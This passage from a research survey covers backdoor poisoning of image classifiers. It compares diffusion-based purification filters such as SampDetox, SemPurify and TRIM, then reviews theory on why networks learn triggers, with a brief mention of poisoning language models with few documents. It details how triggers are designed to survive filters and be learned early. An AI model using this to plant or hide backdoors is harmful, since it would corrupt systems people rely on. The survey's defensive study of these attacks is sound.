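Yang and colleagues first measured how much noise different triggers can withstand. They used ten attacks, with 200 CIFAR-10 images for each. For a clean image x_c and its triggered version x_p, they defined the trigger's visibility as

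v = (1 − SSIM(x_c, x_p)) / 2,

where SSIM is the structural similarity that BDMAE also uses. They then mixed random noise ε into the triggered image,

x_m = (1 − η)·x_p + η·ε,

and used the amount η that changed the network's answer as a measure of robustness. One warped image had a visibility of 0.005 and a robustness of 0.072. An image with SIG, a trigger that lays the stripes of a sine wave over the picture, had values of 0.197 and 0.432. Across the ten attacks, triggers with a visibility below 0.13 gave way to little noise, while those that withstood a lot of noise were easy to see and therefore easy to locate.

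SampDetox has one stage for each case. The first adds weak noise to the whole image x₀ using the standard diffusion formula

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z,

where z is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. Yang and colleagues use 20 steps out of 1,000. With their type of noise schedule, this shifts a pixel by about 5 grey levels out of 255. The diffusion model then removes the noise.

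They justify this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. After t steps, the divergence between the noisy clean image and the noisy triggered image is

½ · ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖x_c − x_p‖².

The difference between the noised versions of x_p and x_c shrinks with every step, so enough noise makes the two images indistinguishable. The same formula applies to any two images, including a stop sign and a speed limit sign, so noise also erases the content the classifier needs. A faint trigger disappears before the content does because x_p is close to x_c, but a strong trigger may last as long as the content.

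The second stage deals with strong triggers. The diffusion model tends to restore clean regions well and triggers badly, so SampDetox compares the image from the first stage with the original, pixel by pixel. It adds up to 120 steps of noise where the two differ most and little where they match, then removes the noise again. At 120 steps the noise is about 25 grey levels. (The printed algorithm multiplies the 120 steps by the similarity, which would put the most noise on unchanged pixels. The explanation in the paper makes clear that the reverse is meant.)

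The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where undefended attacks succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time.

| Trigger | BDMAE: attack success | BDMAE: recovered | ZIP: attack success | ZIP: recovered | SampDetox: attack success | SampDetox: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 by 3 pixels | 2.3% | 90.1% | 7.2% | 86.5% | 2.1% | 90.2% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.5% | 14.9% | 8.7% | 63.8% | 2.0% | 86.7% |
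| Warp (WaNet) | 50.6% | 23.2% | 8.4% | 85.2% | 5.6% | 88.9% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 96.7% | 10.1% | 36.6% | 35.6% | 11.0% | 65.1% |

The first stage alone cut the attack success rate to 1.9% for the blended cartoon but left it at 92.3% for the stripes. Doubling the noise in that stage from 20 to 40 steps lowered clean accuracy from 90.7% to 82.3% over the five attacks with the faintest triggers, without reducing attack success.

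Yang and colleagues also tested attacks that train the network on noisy triggers to make the backdoor more robust. SampDetox kept the success rate of the patch version to 2.3%. The warp version is a weak test of the defence, because at the highest noise level it succeeded only 1.4% of the time with no defence. SampDetox failed against an attack whose trigger is a combination of two natural images. That attack still succeeded 37.3% of the time, because the diffusion model has learned to generate natural objects and can restore them.

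### Whether the diffusion model must match the images

SampDetox loads a separate diffusion model for each dataset. When Yang and colleagues instead used a model pretrained on ImageNet for CIFAR-10, recovered accuracy fell by an average of 8 points for the five more visible attacks and about 1 point for the five fainter ones. Visible triggers receive more noise, so the model has to reconstruct more of the image.

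The loss was much larger on photographs of 100 celebrities with a patch trigger:

| Diffusion model | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4% | 1.3% | 99.3% |
| Trained on the same set of faces | 92.1% | 91.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained on other faces from the same source | 90.3% | 89.7% | 1.3% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 55.5% | 52.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned on faces | 88.6% | 89.3% | 1.5% |

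The attack success rate hardly changes from one model to another, so a defender who measured only that rate would not notice that nearly half of all faces are misclassified after filtering. Fine-tuning solves most of the problem but requires images from the right domain. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet model on 5% of the clean test images.

According to *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), ZIP needs no such training, so a defender can use a general pretrained diffusion model as it is. A poorly matched model would probably still reduce accuracy, since ZIP relies on the model to replace the detail that the blur destroys. In the comparison above, Yang and colleagues gave ZIP the same matched models as SampDetox.

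### SemPurify: describing the picture before blurring it

A restoration based only on a blurred image may fill in the wrong details. Like ZIP, *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) damages each image and then repairs it, but it first extracts a description of the original image. It uses the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a public network that labels the contents of photographs. RAM supplies a list of tags, such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and numerical features that record finer visual detail.

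SemPurify then blurs the image and restores it with Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text. The tags replace the text prompt, and the numerical features enter through an added set of layers. Another network, ControlNet, keeps the layout close to that of the blurred image. Yu and colleagues use an existing restoration checkpoint without training it on the classifier's images.

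The description comes from an image that may contain a trigger, so it could carry the trigger into the restored picture. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog, but RAM's tags still described a church and did not include "dog". RAM should not associate the patch with the attacker's label, because the backdoor is in a different network.

The numerical features contribute more to clean accuracy than the tags do. On Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes, the network with a patch backdoor had a clean accuracy of 83.2% with the features alone, 68.8% with the tags alone and 83.2% with both. Adding the tags raised clean accuracy from 73.4% to 79.4% when the trigger was a blended cartoon elephant, but lowered it from 82.4% to 76.9% for warped images.

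Yu and colleagues tested five attacks on each dataset, two with patches and three with image-wide triggers. The table shows average recovered accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Images | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.9% (88.3%) | 71.7% (75.7%) | 74.5% (78.1%) | 85.0% (86.3%) |
| German traffic signs | 65.7% (97.3%) | 75.3% (81.3%) | 47.0% (51.9%) | 85.8% (90.8%) |
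| Imagenette | 44.8% (80.7%) | 78.8% (81.3%) | 59.1% (85.7%) | 82.6% (83.7%) |

SemPurify has the best recovered accuracy on all three, though it lowers clean accuracy on traffic signs by about 7 points. BDMAE is still better on traffic signs with an ordinary patch, recovering the true label for 97.7% of them, compared with 92.8% for SemPurify. On CIFAR-10 images with an ordinary patch, both filters recovered the true label for 86.2%.

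SampDetox does far worse here than in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who reported clean accuracy above 92% on the same traffic signs. Yu and colleagues did not let any defence use clean data from the task, so they may have used a diffusion model that did not match the signs. Such a mismatch would produce the same pattern as the ImageNet model did on faces.

### Disagreements between the tests

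Published results for the same filter can differ completely. Four papers report recovered accuracy for ZIP on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Patch: attack success | Patch: recovered | Blended: attack success | Blended: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 7.2% | 86.5% | 8.7% | 63.8% |
| Yu and colleagues (cartoon overlay) | 0.9% | 82.1% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| *Lite-BD* (2026) | 100% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 72.4% |
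| Ahlers and colleagues | not reported | 27.2% | not reported | 45.0% |

SampDetox's results on patches are split in the same way, with an attack success rate of 2.1% in the tests by Yang and colleagues and 98.8% in Lite-BD. Patch size may explain part of the disagreement, since Yu and colleagues used patches of only 2 by 2 pixels and ZIP is sensitive to size. The strength of the blur and the choice of diffusion model could also matter. Results for image-wide triggers agree better. In all three of these tests that report attack success, ZIP cut the rate to below 10% for both blended and warped triggers, which supports the case for redrawing the whole image. Stripes are an exception, with a rate of 92.0% in Lite-BD.

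Running times vary just as widely. Ahlers and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per image for ZIP with small images on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Yu and colleagues also used an A100, but with images of 256 by 256 pixels, and measured 1.0 seconds for ZIP, 12.2 for SampDetox, 0.5 for SemPurify and 0.2 for BDMAE. On a consumer GPU, Yang and colleagues instead found ZIP slower than SampDetox, at 13.9 seconds compared with 0.5.

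The number of denoising steps probably explains much of this, because the diffusion network runs once per step. Yang and colleagues used DDIM, a sampling method that skips most of the steps, to cut ZIP's time to 0.35 seconds and SampDetox's to 0.07 seconds. SampDetox's accuracy barely changed. A diffusion filter's time is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps and the image size. SemPurify is fast but needs 5.8 GB of GPU memory, compared with 1.6 GB for ZIP.

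### TRIM: replacing one region at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy return to cutting out suspicious regions, but use a diffusion model to fill the holes. Their filter, TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions), follows the outlines of objects where BDMAE uses a fixed grid. It works as follows:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public network that outlines objects and parts of objects, divides the image into segments. TRIM drops very small segments and merges those that overlap heavily.
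2. TRIM ignores any segment above a size limit, by default a quarter of the image, because it is likely to be the main object or the background.
3. A small pretrained network, ResNet-18, turns each remaining segment into a list of numbers zᵢ. If zᵢ closely matches a segment from an earlier image, TRIM reuses the earlier verdict.
4. For each new segment, TRIM replaces that segment alone and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It uses Stable Diffusion for large images and, for small ones, a classical algorithm that spreads the surrounding pixels into the gap.
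5. The classifier labels each altered image x̃ᵢ. TRIM flags the segment if f(x̃ᵢ) ≠ f(x).
6. TRIM combines all flagged segments into one mask, fills that area of the original image in a single pass, and returns the classifier's label for the result.

The match in step 3 uses the similarity

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = exp(−γ·‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²),

which is 1 for identical segments and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The constant γ sets how fast it falls, and TRIM reuses a verdict when κ exceeds 0.9.

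Step 2 protects clean images, because replacing the main object in one can change its label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, varying the share of candidate regions it may purify. Clean accuracy was 79.1% with no defence, 78.5% with a share of 0.15 and 38.2% with a share of 0.50.

The label test also fails when an image contains two triggers that can each produce the target label on their own. Replacing one of them leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a dominant trigger hides a weaker one, but in their own test with two triggers the attack success rate was only 3.5%.

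### What TRIM costs per image

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy timed each component on a consumer GPU with ImageNet-sized images. In the heavy configuration, segmentation with the full SAM takes 0.53 seconds and one Stable Diffusion replacement takes 5.87 seconds. In the light configuration, a smaller version of SAM takes 0.022 seconds and the classical algorithm takes 0.020 seconds. In both, feature extraction and matching take 0.021 seconds per segment, and each query to a ResNet-50 classifier takes 0.04 seconds.

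At the default size limit, an ImageNet photograph has about 52 segments to test. The following calculation assumes that the cache is empty, that segments are tested one at a time, and that both configurations have the same number of segments.

| Step | Runs | Heavy | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s |
| Features and matching | 52 | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Replacing a segment | 52 | 305.2 s | 1.0 s |
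| Classifier queries | 54 | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Final purification | 1 | 5.9 s | 0.02 s |
| **Total** | | **about 315 s** | **about 4.3 s** |

Five minutes per image does not fit their other measurements. When they varied the size limit, they also recorded the total replacement time per image. At a limit of 0.2, replacing 51 segments took 7.17 seconds, or 0.14 seconds per segment, and the time per segment was the same at every other limit. The component timing is about 42 times higher. In a third test, the whole defence took about 7 seconds per image.

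The paper does not explain the gap. Caching alone cannot account for it, because in the paper's test it avoided at most 72% of replacements on these images, which is less than a fourfold reduction. The 5.87 seconds may be the time for a batch containing all the segments of an image. The heading over the component timings labels them as per-image figures, although the text gives 5.87 seconds as the time for one reconstruction. Seven seconds is the better estimate for the heavy configuration because two separate tests support it. Batching would probably also bring the light configuration below 4.3 seconds, but the paper does not report that configuration's accuracy on large photographs.

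Caching reduces the cost as TRIM processes more images. The share of segments that still needed replacing fell as follows:

| Images processed | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 37.1% | 75.8% |
| 500 | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 27.7% |

With one replacement at a time, the last figure would cut the heavy total from 315 seconds to about 93. The saving depends on how often similar regions recur, and a wrong verdict in the cache can affect later images too. Reusing verdicts too freely also lowers clean accuracy. In one test, it was 73.1% when TRIM required a similarity of 0.95, 62.0% at 0.90 and 24.9% at 0.80.

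### TRIM's results beside ZIP's

| Images and trigger | No defence: attack success | ZIP: clean accuracy | ZIP: attack success | TRIM: clean accuracy | TRIM: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.2% | 78.8% | 5.6% | 87.2% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 100% | 82.5% | 3.6% | 87.9% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 99.0% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 82.5% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 98.1% | 77.6% | 31.4% | 86.0% | 16.3% |
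| ImageNet, patch | 96.0% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 78.7% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, blended | 100% | 63.2% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 6.1% |

TRIM kept more clean accuracy than ZIP in every row of the comparison and stopped more attacks in all but one row. Across the five main attacks, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 3.8% with TRIM and 35.2% with ZIP. The ImageNet averages were 5.1% and 42.6%, but they include an attack that worked only 10.5% of the time with no defence. Without that attack, they are 4.8% and 50.7%. The comparison omits recovered accuracy, so it does not show how often either filter restored the true label.

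TRIM did worst against input-aware triggers, 16.3% of which still succeeded. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy point out that a pattern made for one image seldom matches anything in the cache and is harder to isolate as a region.

The trigger in the "blended" rows appears to be a faint patch, not a pattern over the whole picture, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers in this comparison as 3 by 3 pixels. TRIM would have trouble with an image-wide trigger for the same reason as BDMAE, and its size limit also prevents it from replacing the largest areas. For blended cartoons and warps, the evidence favours SampDetox with a matched model, or SemPurify.

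### Trusting the purifier

Each of these filters adds at least one large pretrained network to the system:

| Filter | Pretrained components | Extra data or training |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP | A diffusion model | None |
| SampDetox | A diffusion model for the image domain | Images from that domain if no such model exists |
| SemPurify | RAM, Stable Diffusion and a restoration checkpoint | None |
| TRIM | SAM, ResNet-18 and Stable Diffusion | None |

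Defenders usually download these components, and backdoored classifiers can also reach users through public model repositories. Yang and colleagues assume that the diffusion model's training data contained no information about the trigger, because otherwise the model might restore the trigger along with the rest of the picture. Yu and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the tagging model. A defender who distrusts the classifier therefore also has to know where the purifier came from.

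## Whether a backdoor needs spare model capacity

A defender who wants to repair a classifier instead of filtering its inputs needs to know how it stores the backdoor. A common answer is that the network has overfitted to the trigger. Guan and colleagues say so in the introduction to their 2024 paper on TTBD, a defence that combines input checks with repair. "Overfitting" can stand for three different claims, and experiments can test each of them:

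- The network has more capacity than its task requires and uses the surplus to store the poisoned images as exceptions.
- The network fits the poisoned images unusually fast, or with unusual confidence.
- The network responds only to the exact trigger in its training images, so a slightly altered trigger fails.

None of these is the textbook meaning of overfitting, which is doing well on training examples and worse on new examples from the same source. A backdoored network does not fit that definition, because it also gives new triggered images the attacker's label. If the face-recognition network that Chen and colleagues attacked had only stored its 50 or so poisoned photographs, it would have classified new photographs with the pattern by the face. Instead it learned a general rule that links the pattern to the label. The rule is false in the real world, but it fits the poisoned training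 data and generalises in the ordinary statistical sense.

The claim about spare capacity could still be true, because a network may need room for an extra rule.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, gave this idea a precise definition. Let H be the set of classifiers that a learner can choose from, D the distribution of clean inputs, and h* a classifier in H that labels every input correctly as +1 or −1. H can memorise k sets on top of h* if there are k non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier ĥ in H meets two conditions:

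- ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ;
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from D.

The memorization capacity is the largest such k. A set Xᵢ can be infinite, such as the set of every image with a particular trigger, so one unit of capacity can store a whole rule instead of a single image.

The relevant capacity is the amount beyond what the task needs. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch its label up to d times across that range. If the true labels switch s times, the memorization capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

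Manoj and Blum also work out the case of linear classifiers. If inputs have d features but clean inputs occupy only an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s. Take three features, where x₃ is always zero in clean data and the true label is the sign of x₁, which lies between −1 and 1. The attacker's trigger adds 0.1 to x₃, and the target label is +1. The classifier

f(x) = sign(x₁ + 20·x₃)

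labels every clean input correctly, because x₃ = 0. On a triggered input, the second term is 2, which outweighs any value of x₁, so the answer is always +1. The one unused dimension holds one backdoor.

In this example, a filter that sets x₃ back to zero removes the trigger completely, much as an autoencoder discards whatever clean images never contain. Fine-tuning on clean data does not change the weight of 20 on x₃, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to x₃, which is zero for every clean input. Something else, such as a penalty on large weights, would have to shrink it. In a deep network, clean images and triggers usually share some weights, so fine-tuning has more effect.

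Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if H can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs that the attacker is able to produce. If it can memorise none, no attack meets their conditions. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k triggers at once. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

m = (VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. The size of the clean training set does not appear in the formula, so the poisoning rate can fall towards zero as that set grows. With enough unused dimensions, the attacker does not even need to know what the clean data look like, because a random direction works as a trigger.

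The proofs assume two classes, a classifier in H with no errors on clean data, a trigger that leaves the true label unchanged, and a learner that minimises training errors. The impossibility result rules out only attacks that fit the clean and poisoned data perfectly, however many clean examples there are. Linear classifiers through the origin have zero capacity when clean data fill a solid convex region, but an attacker might accept a few errors there, like the small loss of clean accuracy in the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues.

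### Regularisation as a defence

Regularisation limits a model's flexibility, typically by penalising large weights during training. In the three-feature example, the squared weights sum to 1 without the backdoor and 401 with it. If the trigger added 1 to x₃ instead of 0.1, a weight of 2 would be enough and the squared weights would sum to 5. A penalty should therefore block weak triggers more easily than strong ones.

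Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured this effect by introducing the poisoned images gradually. They choose the weights w that minimise

L(clean, w) + β·L(poisoned, w) + λ·‖w‖²,

where L is the training loss, λ sets the penalty on large weights, and β rises from 0 to 1. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against β. Its initial slope, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is

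θ = −(2/π) · arctan(∂L/∂β at β = 0).

A value near 1 means the model learns the backdoor as soon as the poisoned images carry any weight, and a value near 0 means it hardly learns the backdoor. Since β is the weight of the poisoned images, not training time, the curve does not show how many training steps the model needs to learn the backdoor.

Cinà and colleagues trained linear classifiers and support vector machines with curved boundaries on pairs of classes, such as handwritten 7s and 1s or photographs of airplanes and frogs. Each pair had 1,500 training images, of which 10% were usually poisoned. For colour photographs, the features came from AlexNet, a pretrained network.

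Strong regularisation flattened the curves. Over a wide range of settings, the classifiers were accurate on clean images and largely ignored the trigger. That range shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible, as expected from the three-feature example. The weights of linear classifiers grew as the classifiers learned the backdoor, but the most flexible support vector machines learned it without such growth. Many of the seven training images that most influenced each prediction contained the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was strongly regularised.

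They advise defenders to regularise as much as clean accuracy allows. This is easy to do when training a model, but the evidence comes mostly from small two-class problems. The experiments show that a backdoor requires large weights or a flexible boundary. They don't show that the model stores individual images as exceptions in surplus parameters, because a linear classifier has the same number of weights at every value of λ.

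### Larger networks

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on all ten classes of Imagenette. ResNet-50 is deeper and has about twice as many parameters.

| Poisoned images | Training epochs | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
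| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

The larger network was more vulnerable in every row, and so were networks trained for longer. The gap between the networks was about 30 points with 5% poisoning and only 6 with 15%, so size mattered most when poisoned images were scarce. But ResNet-50 also learned the clean task better. It may be better at picking up any pattern that predicts the label, in which case the result is weak evidence about spare capacity.

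The slope is much less informative for these networks than for simple classifiers. For ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, the estimate closest to β = 0 was 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poisoning, although attack success was 41.6% in one case and 88.0% in the other.

In a 2023 evaluation, Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored networks, varying the architecture, dataset, poisoning rate, and the size, position and colour of the trigger. Trigger size had more influence than the poisoning rate. Of the four architectures (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet), AlexNet was the most robust.

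That result fits the idea that more powerful networks are easier to backdoor, since AlexNet is the oldest and shallowest of the four. Parameter count does not explain it, because AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, several times as many as GoogLeNet. A network's ability to learn from its images seems to matter more than how many parameters it has, and a defender cannot assume that a compact model is safe.

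### A theory based on separation

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyse how far the trigger moves an input away from the clean data, without considering model capacity. In their model, the attacker adds a fixed vector η to a share ρ of the training inputs and gives them the target label. The attack succeeds if, as the amount of training data grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as the errors of a model trained on clean data.

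Let r be the poisoned model's error on the mixture of clean and triggered data. Let h be the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. When the loss is the absolute error, and the trigger is long enough relative to the distance between the classes, the bounds are

error on clean inputs ≤ (r + C·h) / (1 − ρ),

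error on triggered inputs ≤ (r + C·h) / ρ,

where C is a constant. A longer trigger reduces h, because fewer clean inputs lie that far out, and so improves both bounds. With ρ = 0.01, the second bound multiplies r + C·h by 100, while the first barely changes. A low poisoning rate therefore makes it harder to guarantee that the trigger works, and a high rate weakens the guarantee on clean inputs.

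The best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. If clean data follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger's length must grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore increases the required length by only 41%. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length works there, which could explain why triggers can work even when they are too faint for people to see.

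In a test on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues increased the pixel values of a patch from 15 to 30 on a scale of 255. The attack success rate rose from 87% to 99%.

Wang and colleagues' theory has much in common with Manoj and Blum's. A direction in which clean data never vary is the unused dimension in the linear example. Wang and colleagues also assume that the learner fits the poisoned data as well as it would fit clean data, which a model that is too simple could not do. In both theories, the attacker exploits a gap in the clean data, and the model needs only enough flexibility to treat inputs in that gap differently.

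### A theory of what the network learns first

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow a two-layer network through training. The network receives each image as a row of patches. One patch contains a genuine feature, drawn from K possible features of equal strength, and the others contain noise or background. The attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger and changes the label.

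At the start of training, the weights along each feature grow in proportion to how often the feature appears and how strong it is. Let n be the number of training images, m the number of poisoned ones, u a genuine feature, v the trigger and σ₀ the scale of the initial weights. Ignoring noise, the times at which the network has learned the features and the trigger are roughly

T_features = nK / ((n − m)·σ₀·‖u‖³),

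T_trigger = n / (m·σ₀·‖v‖³).

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and the clean images contain 100 genuine features. Each genuine feature appears in about 495 clean images and the trigger appears in 500, so the network learns them at about the same time if they are equally strong. If the trigger is twice as strong, the network learns it in an eighth of the time. The network can therefore learn the trigger first even when only 1% of the images are poisoned, because the clean images are divided among many features while every poisoned image contains the same trigger.

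The analysis requires m to be small compared with n, because poisoned images pair genuine features with the wrong label, which interferes with the main task. This conflict also strengthens the backdoor, because a poisoned stop sign still looks like a stop sign, and the network can fit the false label only if the trigger outweighs the sign's real features.

In this account, the trigger is one more feature that the network learns in the same way as the others, so the account doesn't involve surplus parameters or stored exceptions. The trigger does have to be nearly independent of the genuine features, which again means it uses a direction the clean data leave free.

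### When a stronger trigger makes the attack weaker

Wang and colleagues predict that stronger triggers work better, but they assume the same trigger in training and in use. An attacker may have to use a weaker one in the real world, for example because a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fix the strength of the trigger in use and vary its strength α in training. For a linear model with squared loss, the weight that the model places on the trigger's direction is approximately

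weight = A·α / (B + C·α²),

where A, B and C depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the regularisation. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls.

The three-feature example shows why. If the training trigger adds 1 to x₃, a weight of 2 fits all the poisoned examples. A real-world trigger that adds only 0.1 then contributes 0.2, too little to override most inputs. A weak training trigger forces the model to learn a large weight, so it later responds to weak triggers too. The faint training pattern that Chen and colleagues used to avoid detection may therefore also make an attack more effective.

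Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning. Clean accuracy increased with training trigger strength, so an attacker who makes that trigger too strong can end up with a more accurate model and a weaker backdoor.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as the poisoning rate approaches zero. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates the trigger strength α needed at a small poisoning rate ρ for two models. The first is linear, and the second adds a single squared term that can align with the trigger, as a simple stand-in for a network that learns its own features.

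In the linear model, poisoning shifts the weights along the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to ρα. A triggered input lies a distance α along that direction, so its score changes by about ρα². α must grow as ρ^(−1/2) to keep this change constant as ρ falls. In the other model, poisoning gives the squared term a coefficient proportional to ρα², and a triggered input multiplies it by α². The change is about ρα⁴, so α only needs to grow as ρ^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poisoned data, an attacker needs a trigger 10 times stronger against the linear model and 3.2 times stronger against the other.

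Seddik and Seddik compared the two models on artificial data with the same averages and variances as MNIST digits. With 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack success rate was 15% for the linear model and 97% for the one with the squared term. They also trained one neural network twice, once with its internal features nearly frozen and once with them free to change. At every poisoning rate they tried, the attack worked with a weaker trigger when the network could learn features. Both versions had the same number of parameters, so this is good evidence that learning features can make a network more vulnerable without making it larger.

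Their formula agrees with the other theories that triggers are cheapest in directions where clean data vary little. (Their explanation of the formula has this the wrong way round.)

The smallest possible attack uses a single example. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a mathematical construction in which an attacker who knows the architecture and training algorithm adds one example in a direction nearly perpendicular to all the clean data. A network that learns from this example has memorised one training point, but it has also learned a rule that applies to any input with the trigger.

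For much larger models, Seddik and Seddik point to a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of malicious documents needed to backdoor a language model was nearly constant across very different model sizes. The squared-term model explains this only in part. It predicts that if the training set grows 10,000 times larger while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the trigger must be 10 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues found no need for a stronger trigger. The older result by Manoj and Blum does allow a fixed number of poisoned examples however large the clean set becomes. However, its bound increases with the flexibility of the model, so it does not explain why the number stayed nearly the same for small and large language models.

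## How backdoors are learned and which inputs trigger them

Two of the three claims about overfitting do not depend on spare capacity. One is that a network fits poisoned images unusually fast or confidently, and the other is that it responds only to the exact trigger used in training. Researchers have tested these claims by recording what happens during training and by changing the trigger afterwards.

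### Networks usually learn poisoned images first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images. For all nine, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six it was almost zero on poisoned images after two epochs (passes through the training set). The exceptions were SIG, which uses stripes as its trigger, and two attacks that work on the network's internal features, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack.

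Training loss falls whether a network learns a rule or memorises images, so attack success is better evidence of which has happened. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports attack success for 13 attacks on CIFAR-10. After 10 epochs, the attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was only 68% to 82%, rising to 90% to 94% by epoch 100. The networks had therefore learned a working rule from trigger to label well before they finished learning the ordinary task.

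Memorisation should look different. If a training set contains a few mislabelled photographs with nothing in common, no other image helps the network fit them, so it tends to fit them late. Guan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (not the group behind TTBD), put this into a formula. When the network takes a training step on an example z′, the loss on another example z falls by roughly

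r(z′, z) ≈ β · ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′),

where β is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Two examples help each other if they push the weights in the same direction. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the training set, and let r_bb, r_cc and r_bc be the average effects between two poisoned examples, two clean ones, and one of each. The loss on poisoned examples then falls faster than the loss on clean ones by

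ρ·r_bb − (1 − ρ)·r_cc + (1 − 2ρ)·r_bc.

With ρ = 0.1, the first term exceeds the second only if r_bb is more than nine times r_cc. Guan and colleagues measured all three terms for patch, blended-image and warping triggers, and the first term dominated in the early epochs. Training on one poisoned image helps the model learn the others because they share a trigger and a label, while clean images from ten classes push the weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues also found that the gradients of poisoned images agree with each other much more closely than those of clean images do, especially early in training.

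Unrelated exceptions would have an r_bb near zero. Early fitting is therefore evidence that the network has learned an easy feature shared by all the poisoned images.

In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) also use "overfitting" to mean relying on features that are easy to learn but unrelated to what the picture shows. Such shortcuts do not require the network to memorise anything. The paper's defence adds a second training task, in which the network reconstructs each image from its internal features. The main part of the network then has to keep genuine visual detail, and the backdoor settles mostly in a small classification head at the end. The defender discards that head and trains a new one on a small set of clean images.

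### Attacks that are learned late

Guan and colleagues also asked what makes some triggers slower to learn. They compared pairs of poisoned images by taking the inner product of their activations at each layer. Images poisoned with a patch resembled each other more than clean images did from the early layers onwards. With a warp, this difference appeared only in deep layers, and the network fitted the poisoned images more slowly.

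They used this to design the Deep Backdoor Attack. The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, starts from random noise, and adjusts the noise until it strongly activates chosen neurons in a deep layer. The attacker then blends the resulting trigger into an image. Each image's trigger starts from different noise, so the triggers have little in common pixel by pixel but activate the same deep neurons.

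One experiment tested whether a model fits poisoned images early enough in training to expose them. 10% of the training set was poisoned, and the 10% of images with the lowest loss were collected after each of the first five epochs. The table gives the largest share of the poisoned images found in any of these five collections. A random selection would find 10%.

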